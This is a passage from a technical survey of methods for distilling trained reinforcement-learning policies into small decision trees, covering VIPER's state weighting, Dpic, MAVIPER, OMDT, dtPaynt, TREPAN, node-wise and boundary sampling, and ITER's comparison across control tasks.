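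The paper has no such comparison on the pole task, where a VIPER tree with a single test achieved the full return of 200, so no weighting could have made a useful tree smaller. It compared VIPER on this task only with fitted Q iteration, which learns a tree by trial and error without an oracle and reached a return of 104.3 after 200,000 episodes.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, applied VIPER's resampling to recordings of the oracle alone, so the tree never chose actions during data collection. On Pong, with small trees, this gave a return of −7.6, against 21.0 for the best trees in the comparison. On three simpler tasks with six tree sizes each, the resampled data gave a lower average return than the plain recordings in 13 of the 18 settings and a higher one in three. Many of the differences are small, and each average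 covers ten trees.

Weighting seems to require data from states the tree itself visits. A good oracle rarely enters critical states, so its recordings may contain too few of them for resampling to emphasise. Resampling also drops some state-action pairs and duplicates others, which makes the data less varied.

### The worst action and the action the tree takes

The weight is the cost of the worst action, which may not be the action the tree takes. With two actions, there is only one wrong choice, so the weight is exactly the cost of a mistake. With more than two actions, a state can get a high weight because of an action that no tree would choose there.

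VIPER's weight therefore does not solve the corridor problem above. Going down in the wrong place ends the episode, so the worst action costs 30 in every cell from −8 to 8, and these cells all have equal weight. The oracle's recording contains eight "left" labels and one "down", so "always left" has the lower weighted error. Running "always left" adds eight more "left" labels, another "down", and a visit to the dead end, which has weight zero. VIPER would choose "always left" in every round and return a policy that earns nothing. Bastani and colleagues' result about this problem uses the actual costs.

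Li, Yu and colleagues raise the same objection in general terms. They write that VIPER's tree learns only to tell right actions from wrong ones, not which wrong actions are less bad. Their method, Dpic, gives every action in every state a cost, $V(s)-Q(s,a)$, and labels each leaf with the action that has the lowest total cost over the states in that leaf.

Suppose a leaf contains eleven states, and the oracle steers left in six and right in five. Steering the wrong way costs 10, and going straight costs 1 in any state. VIPER gives every state a weight of 10, so it chooses the more common label, "left", at a total cost of 50. "Straight" would cost 11, but VIPER cannot choose it because no state in the leaf has that label. In the corridor, Dpic selects "always right" from the oracle's recording alone, because a step to the right costs nothing in any recorded cell, while "always left" costs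 30 at the trapdoor.

Weighting by costs alone worked badly for small trees. On the pole task, Dpic's return at the second-smallest tree size was 17.8, compared with 175.7 for plain copying. Li, Yu and colleagues explain that a small tree soon reaches states unlike those in the recordings. They added a fixed penalty for each disagreement with the oracle, which raised the return to 175.7. Some variant of Dpic had the highest return in 15 of the 18 settings, but the comparison included four variants of Dpic and only three other methods, and the researchers chose the penalty's size by the returns it produced.

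Both methods are also limited because their costs assume that the oracle takes over after a single wrong action. In the earlier example of the cart that drifts sideways under a leaning pole, a wrong push half a unit from the centre has almost no cost, because the oracle would bring the cart back. The cost rises only near the edge of the track, where one more wrong push makes recovery impossible. VIPER therefore concentrates the training data on the last states from which the cart can be saved. A shallow tree may learn an emergency manoeuvre for those states instead of the gentle correction that would have kept the cart away from the edge.

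### Errors in the Q-values

The weight is a small difference between two large estimates, so modest errors in the Q-values can change it greatly. Suppose there are two actions, and 99 of every 100 states are harmless, with a true weight of 0.1, while one is critical, with a weight of 50. With exact Q-values, the critical state gets 83% of the draws. Suppose instead that each Q-value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the oracle takes the action with the higher estimate, the weight is never negative, so the errors do not cancel out. The average weight of a harmless state rises to about 1.1, and the critical state's share falls to about 31%.

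The Q-network's errors are probably largest where the weights matter most. It learns from the actions taken during training, and a trained network rarely takes the worst action. Its training data also includes few of the strange states that a half-trained tree reaches. With a simulator that can restart from any state, one can check a weight by taking the wrong action, letting the oracle continue, and comparing the return with that of a run from the same state in which the oracle chooses every action.

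### Probabilities in place of Q-values

Many networks have no Q-values at all. Policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, train a network that gives each action a probability. For these, Bastani and colleagues set

$$Q(s,a)=\log\pi^*(a\mid s),$$

so the weight becomes the difference between the log probabilities of the most and the least likely action. The justification comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which an agent also earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. The best policy for such an agent satisfies

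$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}},$$

with rewards scaled so that the bonus counts equally. Taking logarithms shows that a difference between two log probabilities in the same state equals the difference between the Q-values.

Ordinary policy-gradient training does not enforce this relation. The network can give one action a high probability even when the choice hardly matters. Suppose it pushes left with probability 0.999 in a harmless state and 0.9 in a critical one. The log-probability gaps are 6.9 and 2.2, so the harmless state gets about three times the weight of the critical state.

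The logarithm also compresses the range of weights. Even an action to which the network gives a one-in-a-million probability produces a gap of only about 14. A mistake that is 500 times as bad as another can therefore hardly get 500 times the weight, unless the network is almost undecided in the state where the mistake is less serious.

Bastani and colleagues used log probabilities for their pole tree, but their comparison with DAgger used a Q-network, so it provides no evidence for using log probabilities. Garrido-Merchán, who used VIPER as a baseline for a PPO network, weighted states by the gap between the two highest action scores before the network converts them into probabilities. This weight compares the chosen action with the runner-up rather than the worst action, but it still measures the network's confidence.

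### Copying the Q-values themselves

A tree can also learn the Q-values directly. Each leaf stores an estimate for every action, and the tree takes the action with the highest estimate. It needs no separate weights because the estimates already reflect how much worse a wrong action is. *Improved Policy Extraction via Online Q-Value Distillation* (Jhunjhunwala, Lee and colleagues, 2020) uses this approach, as does Jhunjhunwala's earlier thesis, *Policy Extraction via Online Q-Value Distillation*. The thesis uses a Bayesian tree, which treats its splits as uncertain, and builds it *online*, updating it as data arrive rather than refitting it from scratch.

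The approach can fail badly with an ordinary regression tree. Li, Yu and colleagues fitted such trees to their oracles' Q-values. On MountainCar and Acrobot, the trees got the worst possible return at every size, and on the pole task their return never exceeded 27 out of 200.

One likely reason is that Q-values vary far more between states than between actions. In MountainCar, both the best and the worst action have high values near the goal and low values far from it. A regression tree lowers its error most by separating states near the goal from those far away, and it may run out of splits before it reaches the small differences that determine the action. We can infer little from this about the Bayesian trees, which learn differently.

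### Several agents at once

When several agents act together, the harm from one agent's mistake depends on what the others do. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends VIPER to this case in two ways, with one tree per agent.

IVIPER, the simpler method, trains each agent's tree separately. While the tree controls one agent, the networks control all the others. A state's weight is how much that agent would lose by taking its worst action if the others acted as their networks would. But the trees eventually have to work together, and a small tree may not act as the network it replaces would have.

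MAVIPER lets all the trees drive together and averages the weight over the possible actions of the other agents. If $a_{-i}$ stands for those actions, the weight for agent *i* is

$$w_i(s)=\mathbb E_{a_{-i}}\Big[Q_i(s,\pi_i^*(s),a_{-i})-\min_{a_i}Q_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})\Big].$$

Suppose a door opens only if two robots push it at once, and failing to open it lowers the reward by 10. If the partner is sure to push, a robot that doesn't push loses 10. If the partner is equally likely to push or not, the robot loses 5 on average. In another state, a mistake loses 8 whatever the partner does. IVIPER would draw the door state more often than this one, because it gives the door a weight of 10, while MAVIPER would draw it less often, because it uses the average of 5. Averaging can therefore lower the weight of states where success depends on acting together.

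MAVIPER also coordinates the agents while it builds their trees. It grows the trees in turn, one level at a time, and predicts what each finished tree would do in every training state. It then drops the states in which too few agents would act correctly, because one agent's correct action is of little use there if the others fail.

Milani and colleagues tested IVIPER and MAVIPER on three simulated tasks, using trees with a maximum depth of 6. In one task, two defenders have to cover two targets without letting an opponent work out which one is real. The researchers report that both methods generally did better than trees fitted to plain recordings or trained by fitted Q iteration, and that MAVIPER's agents coordinated better than IVIPER's.

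### When the oracle's policy is too complex for the tree

Weighting the states, even perfectly, does not change their labels, and the oracle's action may be bad for a tree that cannot carry out the rest of the oracle's plan. *PotholeWorld*, a task from *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021), illustrates this. A car drives 50 units along a three-lane road. The first lane is smooth but gives 10% less reward per unit. The other two have potholes, and each one the car hits reduces the reward by 5.

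A large policy can memorise the potholes and weave around them, for a return close to 50. A tree with few tests cannot do this, so its best policy is to stay in the first lane, for a return of 45. Always driving in the second lane would hit about 17 potholes and give a return of roughly −33. Topin and colleagues found that VIPER's shallow trees attempted to copy the oracle's weaving and got low returns. Giving more weight to states near the potholes does not help, because a tree too small to represent the potholes has to be trained on the label "first lane", which the oracle rarely gives.

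Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, measured what imitation costs on 13 small tasks. Their method, OMDT, ignores the oracle and searches for the tree with the highest return. It describes the task and the tree as one large optimisation problem with linear constraints, in which some variables must be whole numbers, and hands it to a standard solver. Vos and Verwer gave VIPER exact Q-values, so poor estimates cannot explain its failures. These are some of the results for trees of depth 3, with a random policy scored as 0 and the best possible policy of any size as 1:

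| Task | VIPER | OMDT after two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 4 × 4 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Frozen Lake, 12 × 12 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Tiger and antelope | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| XOR | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Blackjack | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.80 | 0.43 |

OMDT scored higher on eight of the 13 tasks, tied on three and scored lower on two, one of them by only 0.01.

In Frozen Lake, the agent must cross slippery ice to a goal without falling into holes. Vos and Verwer drew the paths on the 12 × 12 map and found that VIPER's tree used some of its eight leaves for the right side of the lake, which the oracle often visits but the tree never reaches. On the left side, where the tree does go, it falls into holes. Training on the states the tree visits should reduce this waste but does not eliminate it, probably because VIPER's pool keeps the oracle's first episodes and those of all earlier trees.

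The XOR result has another cause. The right action in that task depends on two features together, and neither is informative alone. Greedy tree learners are known to struggle with such problems. A better search over the same labelled pairs might have closed the gap.

*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a simpler policy that performs almost as well as the best one. In a slippery maze, the best policy reaches the exit in 12.8 steps on average, and a tree needs depth 4 to represent it. A different policy takes 13.3 steps and fits in a tree of depth 2. A tree learner that imitates the best policy does not search for alternatives like the second one.

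Their program, dtPaynt, starts from all trees up to a given depth and computes the best policy that uses only actions some tree in this set could take. If one of the trees can represent that policy, the search of that set ends. If not, the program splits the set and examines each part, dropping any part whose best policy cannot beat the best tree so far. For one task with 1.5 million states, a tree that copied an optimal policy had 236 tests, and dtPaynt reduced it to 22 with a loss in return of less than 1%.

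### What direct optimisation needs

OMDT and dtPaynt need a complete model of the task, including a list of the states and the probability of every transition. VIPER needs only a simulator. Bastani and colleagues had no model of Atari Pong's dynamics, and the game's states cannot be listed in full because its positions and speeds are continuous.

Large state spaces are a problem even with a model. OMDT's result on tic-tac-toe, which has 2,424 states, was still poor after two hours, while VIPER took about 21 seconds. dtPaynt usually did better than OMDT on larger tasks, but most of its runs timed out before searching all the trees. On two tasks with about a million states, its trees scored 0.76 and 0.85 on the same scale from random to optimal.

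Topin and colleagues' own method, CUSTARD, doesn't need a model. It changes the task so the agent must ask questions before it acts, such as whether the position is above 25. The agent sees only the answers, receives a small penalty for each question, and starts again with no answers after every action. Any policy it learns in this task is a decision tree, so ordinary reinforcement learning can train the tree in a simulator. In a task about assembling an item from its parts, CUSTARD's best version matched VIPER's return with trees of average depth 3.9, compared with 6 for VIPER. However, the tasks were small, and the agent has to learn which questions to ask as well as how to act.

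All three methods optimise the return and need no trained network to imitate, which suits someone who wants a small controller. But the tree they produce may not explain an existing network. A tree that stays in the smooth lane does not describe a network that weaves between the potholes, even though the tree drives the road well.

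## Choosing each query adaptively

*Active sampling* uses the labels collected so far, and the tree fitted to them, to choose which state the oracle labels next, whereas VIPER changes how much each visited state counts. Dataset aggregation is partly active because each tree's mistakes affect which states enter the data, but the method still takes whatever states the run visits.

The gain is largest in one dimension. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, and the oracle goes left below some threshold and right above it. Finding the threshold to within 0.001 takes a grid of about 1,000 points, but only ten queries with bisection. The first query is 0.5. If the answer is "right", the threshold lies in the lower half, so the next query is 0.25. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries shrink it to 1/1,024 of its length. Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis note that finding such a switching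 point takes a binary search at best.

Bisection can locate a boundary in few queries, but only after two states with different labels have been found. In the one-split example from the first section, the oracle goes left only between 0.2 and 0.6. Queries at 0 and 1 both return "right", so they don't reveal that a boundary exists. A query at 0.5 reveals the left region, but if that region were only 0.01 wide, it would take about 300 random queries to hit it with 95% probability.

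### From a threshold to a surface

With *d* features, the boundary between two actions is a surface of *d* − 1 dimensions, and one bisection finds a single point on it. To map the whole surface to within ε, one can lay parallel lines through the state space, ε apart, and bisect along each. If the surface is not too steep, the number of queries is roughly

$$\left(\frac1\varepsilon\right)^{d-1}\log_2\frac1\varepsilon\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad\left(\frac1\varepsilon\right)^{d}$$

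for a grid. At an accuracy of 0.001, bisection saves a factor of about 100 in any number of dimensions. But with four features it still takes 10<sup>10</sup> queries, so nobody would ask for that accuracy. At an accuracy of 0.1, a four-dimensional grid has 10,000 points and bisection takes about 4,000 queries, which is hardly worth the trouble.

A boundary with a known shape is much easier to find. The invented oracle for the cart and pole tests a single weighted sum of the features, so its boundary is a hyperplane in four dimensions. Four well-spread points determine that hyperplane, and four bisections of ten queries each would find them. But a trained network's boundary is rarely this simple, and nobody knows its shape in advance.

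Knowing exactly where the boundaries are is not enough to determine the best small tree. Suppose bisection has located both thresholds in the one-split example, with ten queries close to 0.2 and ten close to 0.6, each group having half its queries on each side of the threshold. A tree with one split gets five of these 20 states wrong whether it splits at 0.2 or at 0.6, so CART scores the two splits equally. The better split was clearly 0.6 under uniform sampling and 0.2 on the 70/20/10 sample. Queries concentrated near the boundaries don't show how often each region occurs, so that information has to come from elsewhere, such as rollouts or density-ratio weights.

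### Extra states for deep nodes

Another way to use queries keeps the proportions intact. CART splits its data at every test, so it has few examples for choosing the tests near the bottom of a tree. If every test splits the data evenly, 30,000 labelled pairs leave about 29 per group after ten tests. With so few examples, a handful of unrepresentative states can determine a test's threshold.

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, describes TREPAN, a 1996 algorithm that replenishes the data at each node. Each node keeps the tests that lead to it, such as "*θ* above 0.02" and "*ω* at most 0.1". TREPAN generates random examples that satisfy these tests, uses the network to label them, and chooses the split using at least 1,000 examples, counting both recorded and generated ones. Without the generated examples, three successive even splits of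 a heart-disease dataset with 303 patients would leave about 38 per group.

TREPAN also chooses which node to split next. It gives each node *n* the score

$$f(n)=\text{reach}(n)\times\big(1-\text{fidelity}(n)\big),$$

where reach is the estimated share of examples that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. The score is thus the node's contribution to the tree's total error. A node that 40% of examples reach, with a fidelity of 90%, scores 0.04. A node that 10% reach, with a fidelity of 50%, scores 0.05, so TREPAN splits it first. If the number of tests is limited, this order spends them where they can remove the most error.

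To decide whether a node needs splitting, TREPAN queries until it is 95% confident that at least 95% of the examples there have the same label. If every answer agrees, about 59 queries are enough, because a node with a smaller majority would give 59 identical answers less than 5% of the time.

Craven and Shavlik evaluated TREPAN on networks trained as classifiers, rather than policies, using four datasets and at most 15 tests per tree. The trees agreed with their networks on 86% to 96% of the test examples. On a task of recognising protein-coding regions in DNA, TREPAN's trees had ten tests on average and an accuracy of 91.4%, while C4.5, a standard tree learner, used 155 tests and reached 90.3%. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra queries, because C4.5 learned from the original labels rather than the network's, and TREPAN could use a richer kind of test, which checks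 whether at least *m* of *n* conditions hold.

### Drawing from a mixture of Gaussians

TREPAN draws each feature separately from its values in the training data, which ignores the relationships between features. For example, if a test on the path requires a pendulum's cos *θ* to be above 0.9, its sin *θ* has to lie between −0.44 and 0.44, but TREPAN would draw the sine from its whole recorded range.

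*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) draws states from a *Gaussian mixture* instead. The mixture describes the recorded states as clusters. Each cluster $j$ has a share $\phi_j$ of the states and, for every feature $i$, a mean $\mu_{ji}$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_{ji}$. Features are independent within a cluster, but different clusters can have different combinations of values, so enough narrow clusters placed along the pendulum's circle can follow its shape.

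The tests on the way to a node restrict each feature to an interval from $s_i$ to $t_i$. The share of cluster *j* that satisfies them all, times the cluster's size, is

$$\tilde\phi_j=\phi_j\prod_i\big[\Phi(b_{ji})-\Phi(a_{ji})\big].$$

Here $a_{ji}=(s_i-\mu_{ji})/\sigma_{ji}$ is the lower end of the interval, measured in standard deviations from the cluster's mean, and $b_{ji}$ is the same for the upper end $t_i$. Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. The algorithm picks a cluster with probability proportional to $\tilde\phi_j$ and then draws each feature from that cluster's normal distribution, restricted to the interval. For example, two equally large clusters of pole states might both have a standard deviation of 0.05 in the angle, with the first centred on 0 and the second on 0.1. At a node that requires an angle above 0.1, the values of $\tilde\phi_j$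 are proportional to 0.023 and 0.5, so about 96% of the new states come from the second cluster.

Each draw satisfies the tests, so the method discards none. The older *born-again* method draws from the whole distribution and discards the states that do not reach the node. If one state in 1,000 reaches the node, the older method needs about 200,000 draws to get 200 usable states.

The new states are drawn from the mixture restricted to the node, so the labels there keep their correct proportions, and the best split is the one CART would find with unlimited data from the same distribution. Bastani and colleagues prove that, if no two splits tie for best, their tree converges to the ideal greedy tree built from these splits as the number of samples per node grows. They don't prove that it converges to the network, since the ideal greedy tree has the same limited size and, like CART, chooses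 each split without considering later ones.

More data per node should make the tree less dependent on chance. To measure this, Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from one model of diabetes risk and compared each pair node by node. With 2,000 samples per node, 52% of the tests were identical, compared with 22% for born-again trees. With 20,000 samples, the figures were 67% and 25%. Instability is a serious problem for dataset aggregation with trees, as in the example where one more batch of data moved the best split from 0.2 to 0.6. Extra samples would remove the instability caused by small groups, but not the instability caused by a change in the state distribution.

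The same paper tested three control policies, with 100 recorded states for fitting and 100 for testing. On the pole task, node-wise sampling gave higher fidelity than both CART and the born-again method at every tree size. On MountainCar, its trees agreed with the policy in 81.3% of the test states, compared with 78.6% for CART. On Pendulum, where the action is a continuous torque, its trees had a mean squared error of 0.56, compared with 1.66 for CART.

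CART had only the 100 recorded states to learn from, while the new method queried the policy 200 times per node on the pole task. Part of the new method's advantage must therefore come from having more labels, regardless of how it chose the states. The born-again method also generates new states, so the comparison with it is better evidence for choosing states node by node. All these figures measure agreement with the policy rather than return. The pole policy was also a table of optimal actions for a discretised version of the task, not a neural network.

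A tree of depth 3 trained on 30,000 labelled pairs has thousands of pairs at each test, so it would gain little from node-wise queries. A tree like Farooq and Iqbal's for drones, with about 1,800 leaves, has only about 50 pairs per leaf on average, so node-wise queries could improve its lower tests.

### When the inputs have to be reachable

In a classification task such as diagnosis, an odd generated example describes, at worst, an unlikely patient. In reinforcement learning, a generated state may be impossible, or possible but unreachable by any policy that will ever run. Sampling from a Gaussian mixture produces fewer impossible states but doesn't eliminate them, because the mixture's clusters are oval with gradual edges, while real constraints have sharp boundaries.

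The mixture also depends on whose states it describes. Suppose it describes the states the oracle visits in the pole task, where the angle has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.02. A node that requires an angle above 0.12 then lies six standard deviations out. The sampler can still produce 200 states there, but nearly all of them lie within about 0.01 of 0.12, because the bell curve falls so steeply. They provide almost no information about an angle of 0.2. The algorithm would rarely split such a node anyway, since it ranks splits by impurity multiplied by the chance of reaching the node. Node-wise querying therefore still gives the tree little useful data about states the oracle rarely visits.

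One could fit the mixture to the states the *tree* visits and refit it after each round of dataset aggregation. To also rule out impossible states, one could run the tree in the environment and keep only the visited states that satisfy the node's tests. This is the born-again method with environment steps in place of random draws. If one step in 1,000 reaches the node, collecting 200 states takes about 200,000 steps, or 400 full episodes of the pole task. A simulator that can restart from a stored state would reduce the number of steps, because short runs could begin from states already known to reach the node.

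### Queries near the action boundaries

If an oracle takes the same action throughout a region, another query in the middle of it will probably return the same answer. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (Pokou, 2026) builds on this observation. The boundaries between regions and the action in each region determine the whole policy. States far from a boundary provide little information about where it lies, so queries should concentrate near it.

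The theory covers problems whose optimal policies have a regular form, such as inventory control, where it is best to order more stock whenever the level falls below a threshold. The conditions include actions that change monotonically with the state, convex regions, and a limited number of separate pieces. Under these conditions, the complexity of the boundaries depends on the number of actions, not the number of states. Pokou also proves that the advantage can disappear entirely if the regions break into ever more pieces or stop being convex, or if the actions no longer change monotonically with the state.

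Trained networks often violate these conditions. The MountainCar network from the section on even sampling had scattered patches in one corner where it did not accelerate. Before those patches were found, a query in that corner would have seemed far from the boundary. Pokou's experiments estimate quantities from the theory and do not compare learning algorithms, so they give no evidence about trees.

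One can find states near a boundary by repeatedly bisecting the line between two recorded states with different labels. Ten queries narrow the crossing point to a thousandth of the original distance, but the states along the line may be impossible, as some of ORCAID's cluster centres are.

*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) does fit trees to boundary states. It uses a version of SILVER, a method that other researchers introduced in 2025, which searches for boundaries using *Shapley values*. A feature's Shapley value in a state is the share of the network's output credited to that feature, averaged over all the orders in which the features could be revealed.

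1. Run the network for 1,000 episodes and compute the Shapley values of all features in the sampled states.
2. Divide the lists of Shapley values into as many clusters as there are actions.
3. For each pair of clusters, find a point equally far from both centres.
4. Convert that point back into a state and ask the network for its action there.
5. Fit a tree, or a regression formula, to the labelled points.

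They added the fourth step. The original version inferred the labels from the clusters, which works with two actions but becomes ambiguous when a point lies near several clusters.

The video game MsPacman has nine actions and therefore 36 pairs of clusters, so the tree learns from 36 labelled states. Each state has 16 features, which another network computes from the screen. A flat boundary in 16 dimensions takes 16 points to determine, but each pair of actions gets only one. That point also gives the action on only one side of the boundary. If the boundary is at 0.2 and the only query there returns "left", the label doesn't show where the other action begins. And a point halfway between two clusters of Shapley values may not be a state where the network rates the two actions about equally. Qian and Zhao report that their simple models remain competitive in the games, but 36 states still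 seem far too few to show what the network does across a whole game.

### Keeping only the disagreements

A related method runs dataset aggregation but keeps only the visited states where the learner and the oracle disagree. Once the learner is fairly accurate, most of its mistakes lie close to the oracle's decision boundaries, so this filter also concentrates the data there.

*Robust Neural Policy Distillation of Long-Horizon FCS-MPC* (Sheng, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2026) applies the filter to a circuit that raises an input of about 120 volts to 180 volts. The expert is a search program that looks five steps ahead and picks one of four switch settings. The learner is a small neural network, trained first on about 204,000 labelled pairs from the expert's runs and then on another 50,000 states from its own runs where its choice differed from the expert's.

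When the input voltage and the load changed at random, adding the disagreements cut the mean squared error of the current from 1.06 to 0.20. When the circuit's components varied as well, the error was slightly higher with the disagreements (0.294) than without them (0.282), although the output voltage overshot less. Sheng and colleagues compared the filter only with training that used no dataset aggregation, so their results support training on the learner's own states, but we can't tell from them whether dropping the agreements helped.

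They also varied the number of disagreements from 0 to 12,000. A few thousand gave most of the improvement, and at 12,000 several measures of overshoot got worse again. They suggest this happened because states near switching boundaries had become too common in the data, and because the expert's labels were less consistent in rarely visited states.

For trees, the evidence is one sentence in *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models*, which reports that adding only the disagreements in ITER made no noticeable difference to performance, so the idea was not pursued. The paper gives no figures. The result is unsurprising, because the filter would only slightly increase the share of disagreements in the data. Only a third of ITER's final dataset, or 10,000 states, comes from the trees' episodes. If tree and oracle agree on 90% of those, the 1,000 disagreements make up 3.3%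 of the full dataset and 4.8% of the filtered one.

A stronger filter could do harm. Suppose a leaf pushes left and the tree has no tests left to split it. In each round the tree visits this leaf 1,000 times, and the oracle agrees 900 times. The filter adds only the other 100 states, labeled "right". If the leaf started with 300 "left" pairs, the "right" pairs outnumber them after four rounds and the leaf switches to "right", which is wrong in 900 of 1,000 visits. Without the filter, 900 new "left" pairs per round would keep the leaf at "left". If the tree could still split the leaf, the filter would help it find the 100 exceptions sooner.

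*Boosting*, a way of combining trees, also puts more weight on the examples that earlier trees got wrong. But it keeps all its trees and adds up their votes, so the earlier trees still handle the easy cases. A single tree has to handle both the easy and the hard cases. A safer way to shrink the data is to keep all the disagreements and one in ten of the agreements, giving each kept agreement a weight of ten so that the proportions stay correct on average.

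### Where a mistake near the boundary costs nothing

Boundary sampling and disagreement filtering conflict with VIPER's weighting, which favors states where a wrong action would lose more expected return. If the oracle takes the action with the highest Q-value, it switches actions where the two highest Q-values are equal. Either action gives the same expected return there, and nearly the same return nearby. With only two actions, VIPER's weight is zero on the boundary, so VIPER almost never draws the states that boundary sampling would query first.

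A short calculation shows how much accuracy at the boundary is worth. Let the state again be a single number, let *p* be the density of visited states near the boundary, and suppose the gap between the two Q-values grows by *c* per unit of distance from it. A tree whose threshold is off by δ takes the wrong action in a strip of width δ. Over *T* steps, it loses about

$$T\int_0^{\delta} p\,c\,u\,du=\tfrac12\,T\,p\,c\,\delta^2 .$$

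For *T* = 500, *p* = 1 and *c* = 10, an error of 0.01 in the threshold reduces reward by 0.25 steps, and an error of 0.001 reduces it by 0.0025. Making the threshold ten times more accurate therefore takes about three extra bisections but recovers only about 0.25 steps of reward. The formula also suggests that precision matters most at boundaries that the tree often crosses and where the Q-values separate steeply on either side.

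Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis face a sharper form of this conflict because they have no network to supply the labels. To find the best action in a state, they simulate each action many times and compare the average returns. Halving the gap between two actions quadruples the number of simulations needed to tell them apart, so a uniformly accurate labelling would spend most of its simulations on states where the choice hardly matters. They therefore stop simulating a state as soon as one action is clearly better. Compared with giving every state the same number of simulations, this lowers their bound on the total by a factor of roughly 1/ε², where ε is the permitted shortfall in value. For ε = 0.05, that factor is about 400, ignoring constants. In their earlier experiments, such adaptive schemes sometimes needed ten times fewer simulations. Yet they also propose refining the grid around the states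 with the smallest gaps, since that is where the best action changes.

Small errors at a boundary can still do harm. The calculation treats the visited states as fixed, but a shifted threshold can change which states are visited. The tree that let the cart drift off its track had thresholds that were only slightly wrong. Each wrong push did almost no harm by itself, but together they moved the cart to states where a wrong push did much more harm.

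With more than two actions, VIPER's weight can also be high on a boundary if a third action is much worse than the two that are tied. A policy-gradient network switches actions where two action probabilities are equal, but the Q-values of those actions may differ there.

Knowing what the tree is for resolves part of the conflict. If the goal is a high return, the tree can be imprecise about the boundaries between actions where the Q-values are close, because the choice of action there has little effect on the return. Those boundaries still have to be accurate for someone who wants to know exactly when the network switches actions.

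### Searching for counterexamples

*Counterexample-guided sampling* uses a solver to look for a state in which the tree breaks a rule. For the pole, the rule might be to push right whenever the pole leans more than 0.1 radians to the right and is still falling that way. Each leaf of a tree covers a box of states, so the solver can check the rule one leaf at a time. If it finds a violation, the oracle labels that state, and the learner adds the pair to the training data and fits a new tree. This repeats until the solver proves that the tree never breaks the rule.

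A solver can find mistakes that sampling would miss. If a tree breaks the rule in one state out of a million, finding a violation with 95% probability takes about three million random queries. But the solver can return impossible states unless the rule also specifies which states can occur.

Adding one counterexample to 30,000 training pairs hardly affects the impurity, so CART may build the same tree again and the solver may return the same state. To prevent this, the new pair needs a large weight, or the learner has to treat the rule as a fixed requirement, which a shallow tree may be unable to meet. If the oracle also breaks the rule in that state, its label won't correct the tree's mistake.

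Gjærum and colleagues built their ship-docking tree with a looser version of this loop, taking new samples from the episodes where the tree had failed. They found those failures by running the tree, so the states were reachable. Targeted sampling worked in practice here, but this is no evidence that a solver would find more useful states than ordinary runs do.

### What adaptive queries can save

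Much of the theory of active learning is about how many labels a learner needs, but getting labels from a network takes very little computation. Labelling 30,000 states with the MountainCar network takes about two billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in around a second. Labelling only 300 states would save less time than it takes to write the program that selects them.

Labels take longer to collect when the expert is a search program or a person. Sheng and colleagues' expert takes 342 microseconds per decision. If the learner agrees with it 92% of the time, as it did on their test data, collecting 50,000 disagreements takes about 625,000 queries, or three and a half minutes. Filtering out the agreements does not save any of this time, because the expert has to label a state before one can tell whether the learner disagrees.

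The number of environment steps matters more, because running the trees took most of the time in ITER. Bisection and node-wise queries need no environment steps, but they don't show which states the tree will reach. They could save steps indirectly if better-placed labels produced a good tree after fewer rounds. The published tests of these methods on trees did not test for this saving. Bastani and colleagues compared fidelity, and ITER's filter left the number of rounds unchanged.

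Smaller training sets also make fitting faster. CART fits 30,000 pairs with a few features in a fraction of a second, so a smaller set saves it little time. A slower learner, such as one that searches for the best tree instead of building one greedily, would benefit more from a well-chosen set of 1,000 pairs.

A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves, however the queries are chosen, but adaptive sampling can help the learner use its tests well. Node-wise queries make the lower tests of a large tree more reliable, and TREPAN's scoring puts a limited number of tests where the most error remains. The score could also multiply each disagreement by the return it loses. TREPAN would then first split the nodes whose mistakes lose the most return, while still drawing its samples at each node in their natural proportions.

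## Experiments that compare the methods

*Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models* provides the most direct comparison of sampling methods. It tests recorded rollouts, bounding-box sampling and ITER on seven control tasks, with one trained network per task. Each method supplies 30,000 labelled pairs. For every task and method, the researchers fit trees with depth limits from 1 to 10, average each tree's return over 100 episodes, and repeat the procedure with ten random seeds.

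The only one of the seven tasks not yet mentioned is CartPole-SwingUp, in which the cart has to swing the pole up before balancing it. A tree solves a task if its average return reaches a threshold, such as 475 of the 500 possible steps for Cart Pole. Pendulum and CartPole-SwingUp have no official threshold, so the researchers watched episodes and set the thresholds at returns that went with a quick, stable swing-up.

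The table gives the smallest tree depth at which each combination solved each task. An entry of ">10" means that no tree up to depth 10 solved the task.

| Task | Rollouts, CART | Rollouts, oblique | Bounding box, oblique | ITER, CART | ITER, oblique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 1 | 1 | >10 | 1 | 1 |
| Cart Pole | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| CartPole-SwingUp | >10 | >10 | >10 | >10 | 7 |
| LunarLander | >10 | >10 | 2 | >10 | 2 |
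| MountainCar | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| MountainCar, continuous | 1 | 1 | 1 (unstable) | 1 | 1 |
| Pendulum | >10 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Sum | at least 38 | at least 37 | at least 35 | at least 35 | 18 |

ITER with oblique trees was the only combination to solve all seven tasks. The sums slightly understate the depth the other combinations needed, because they count each failure as 10 when the tree would have needed a depth of at least 11. Counting failures as 11 gives sums of 41, 39, 37 and 37.

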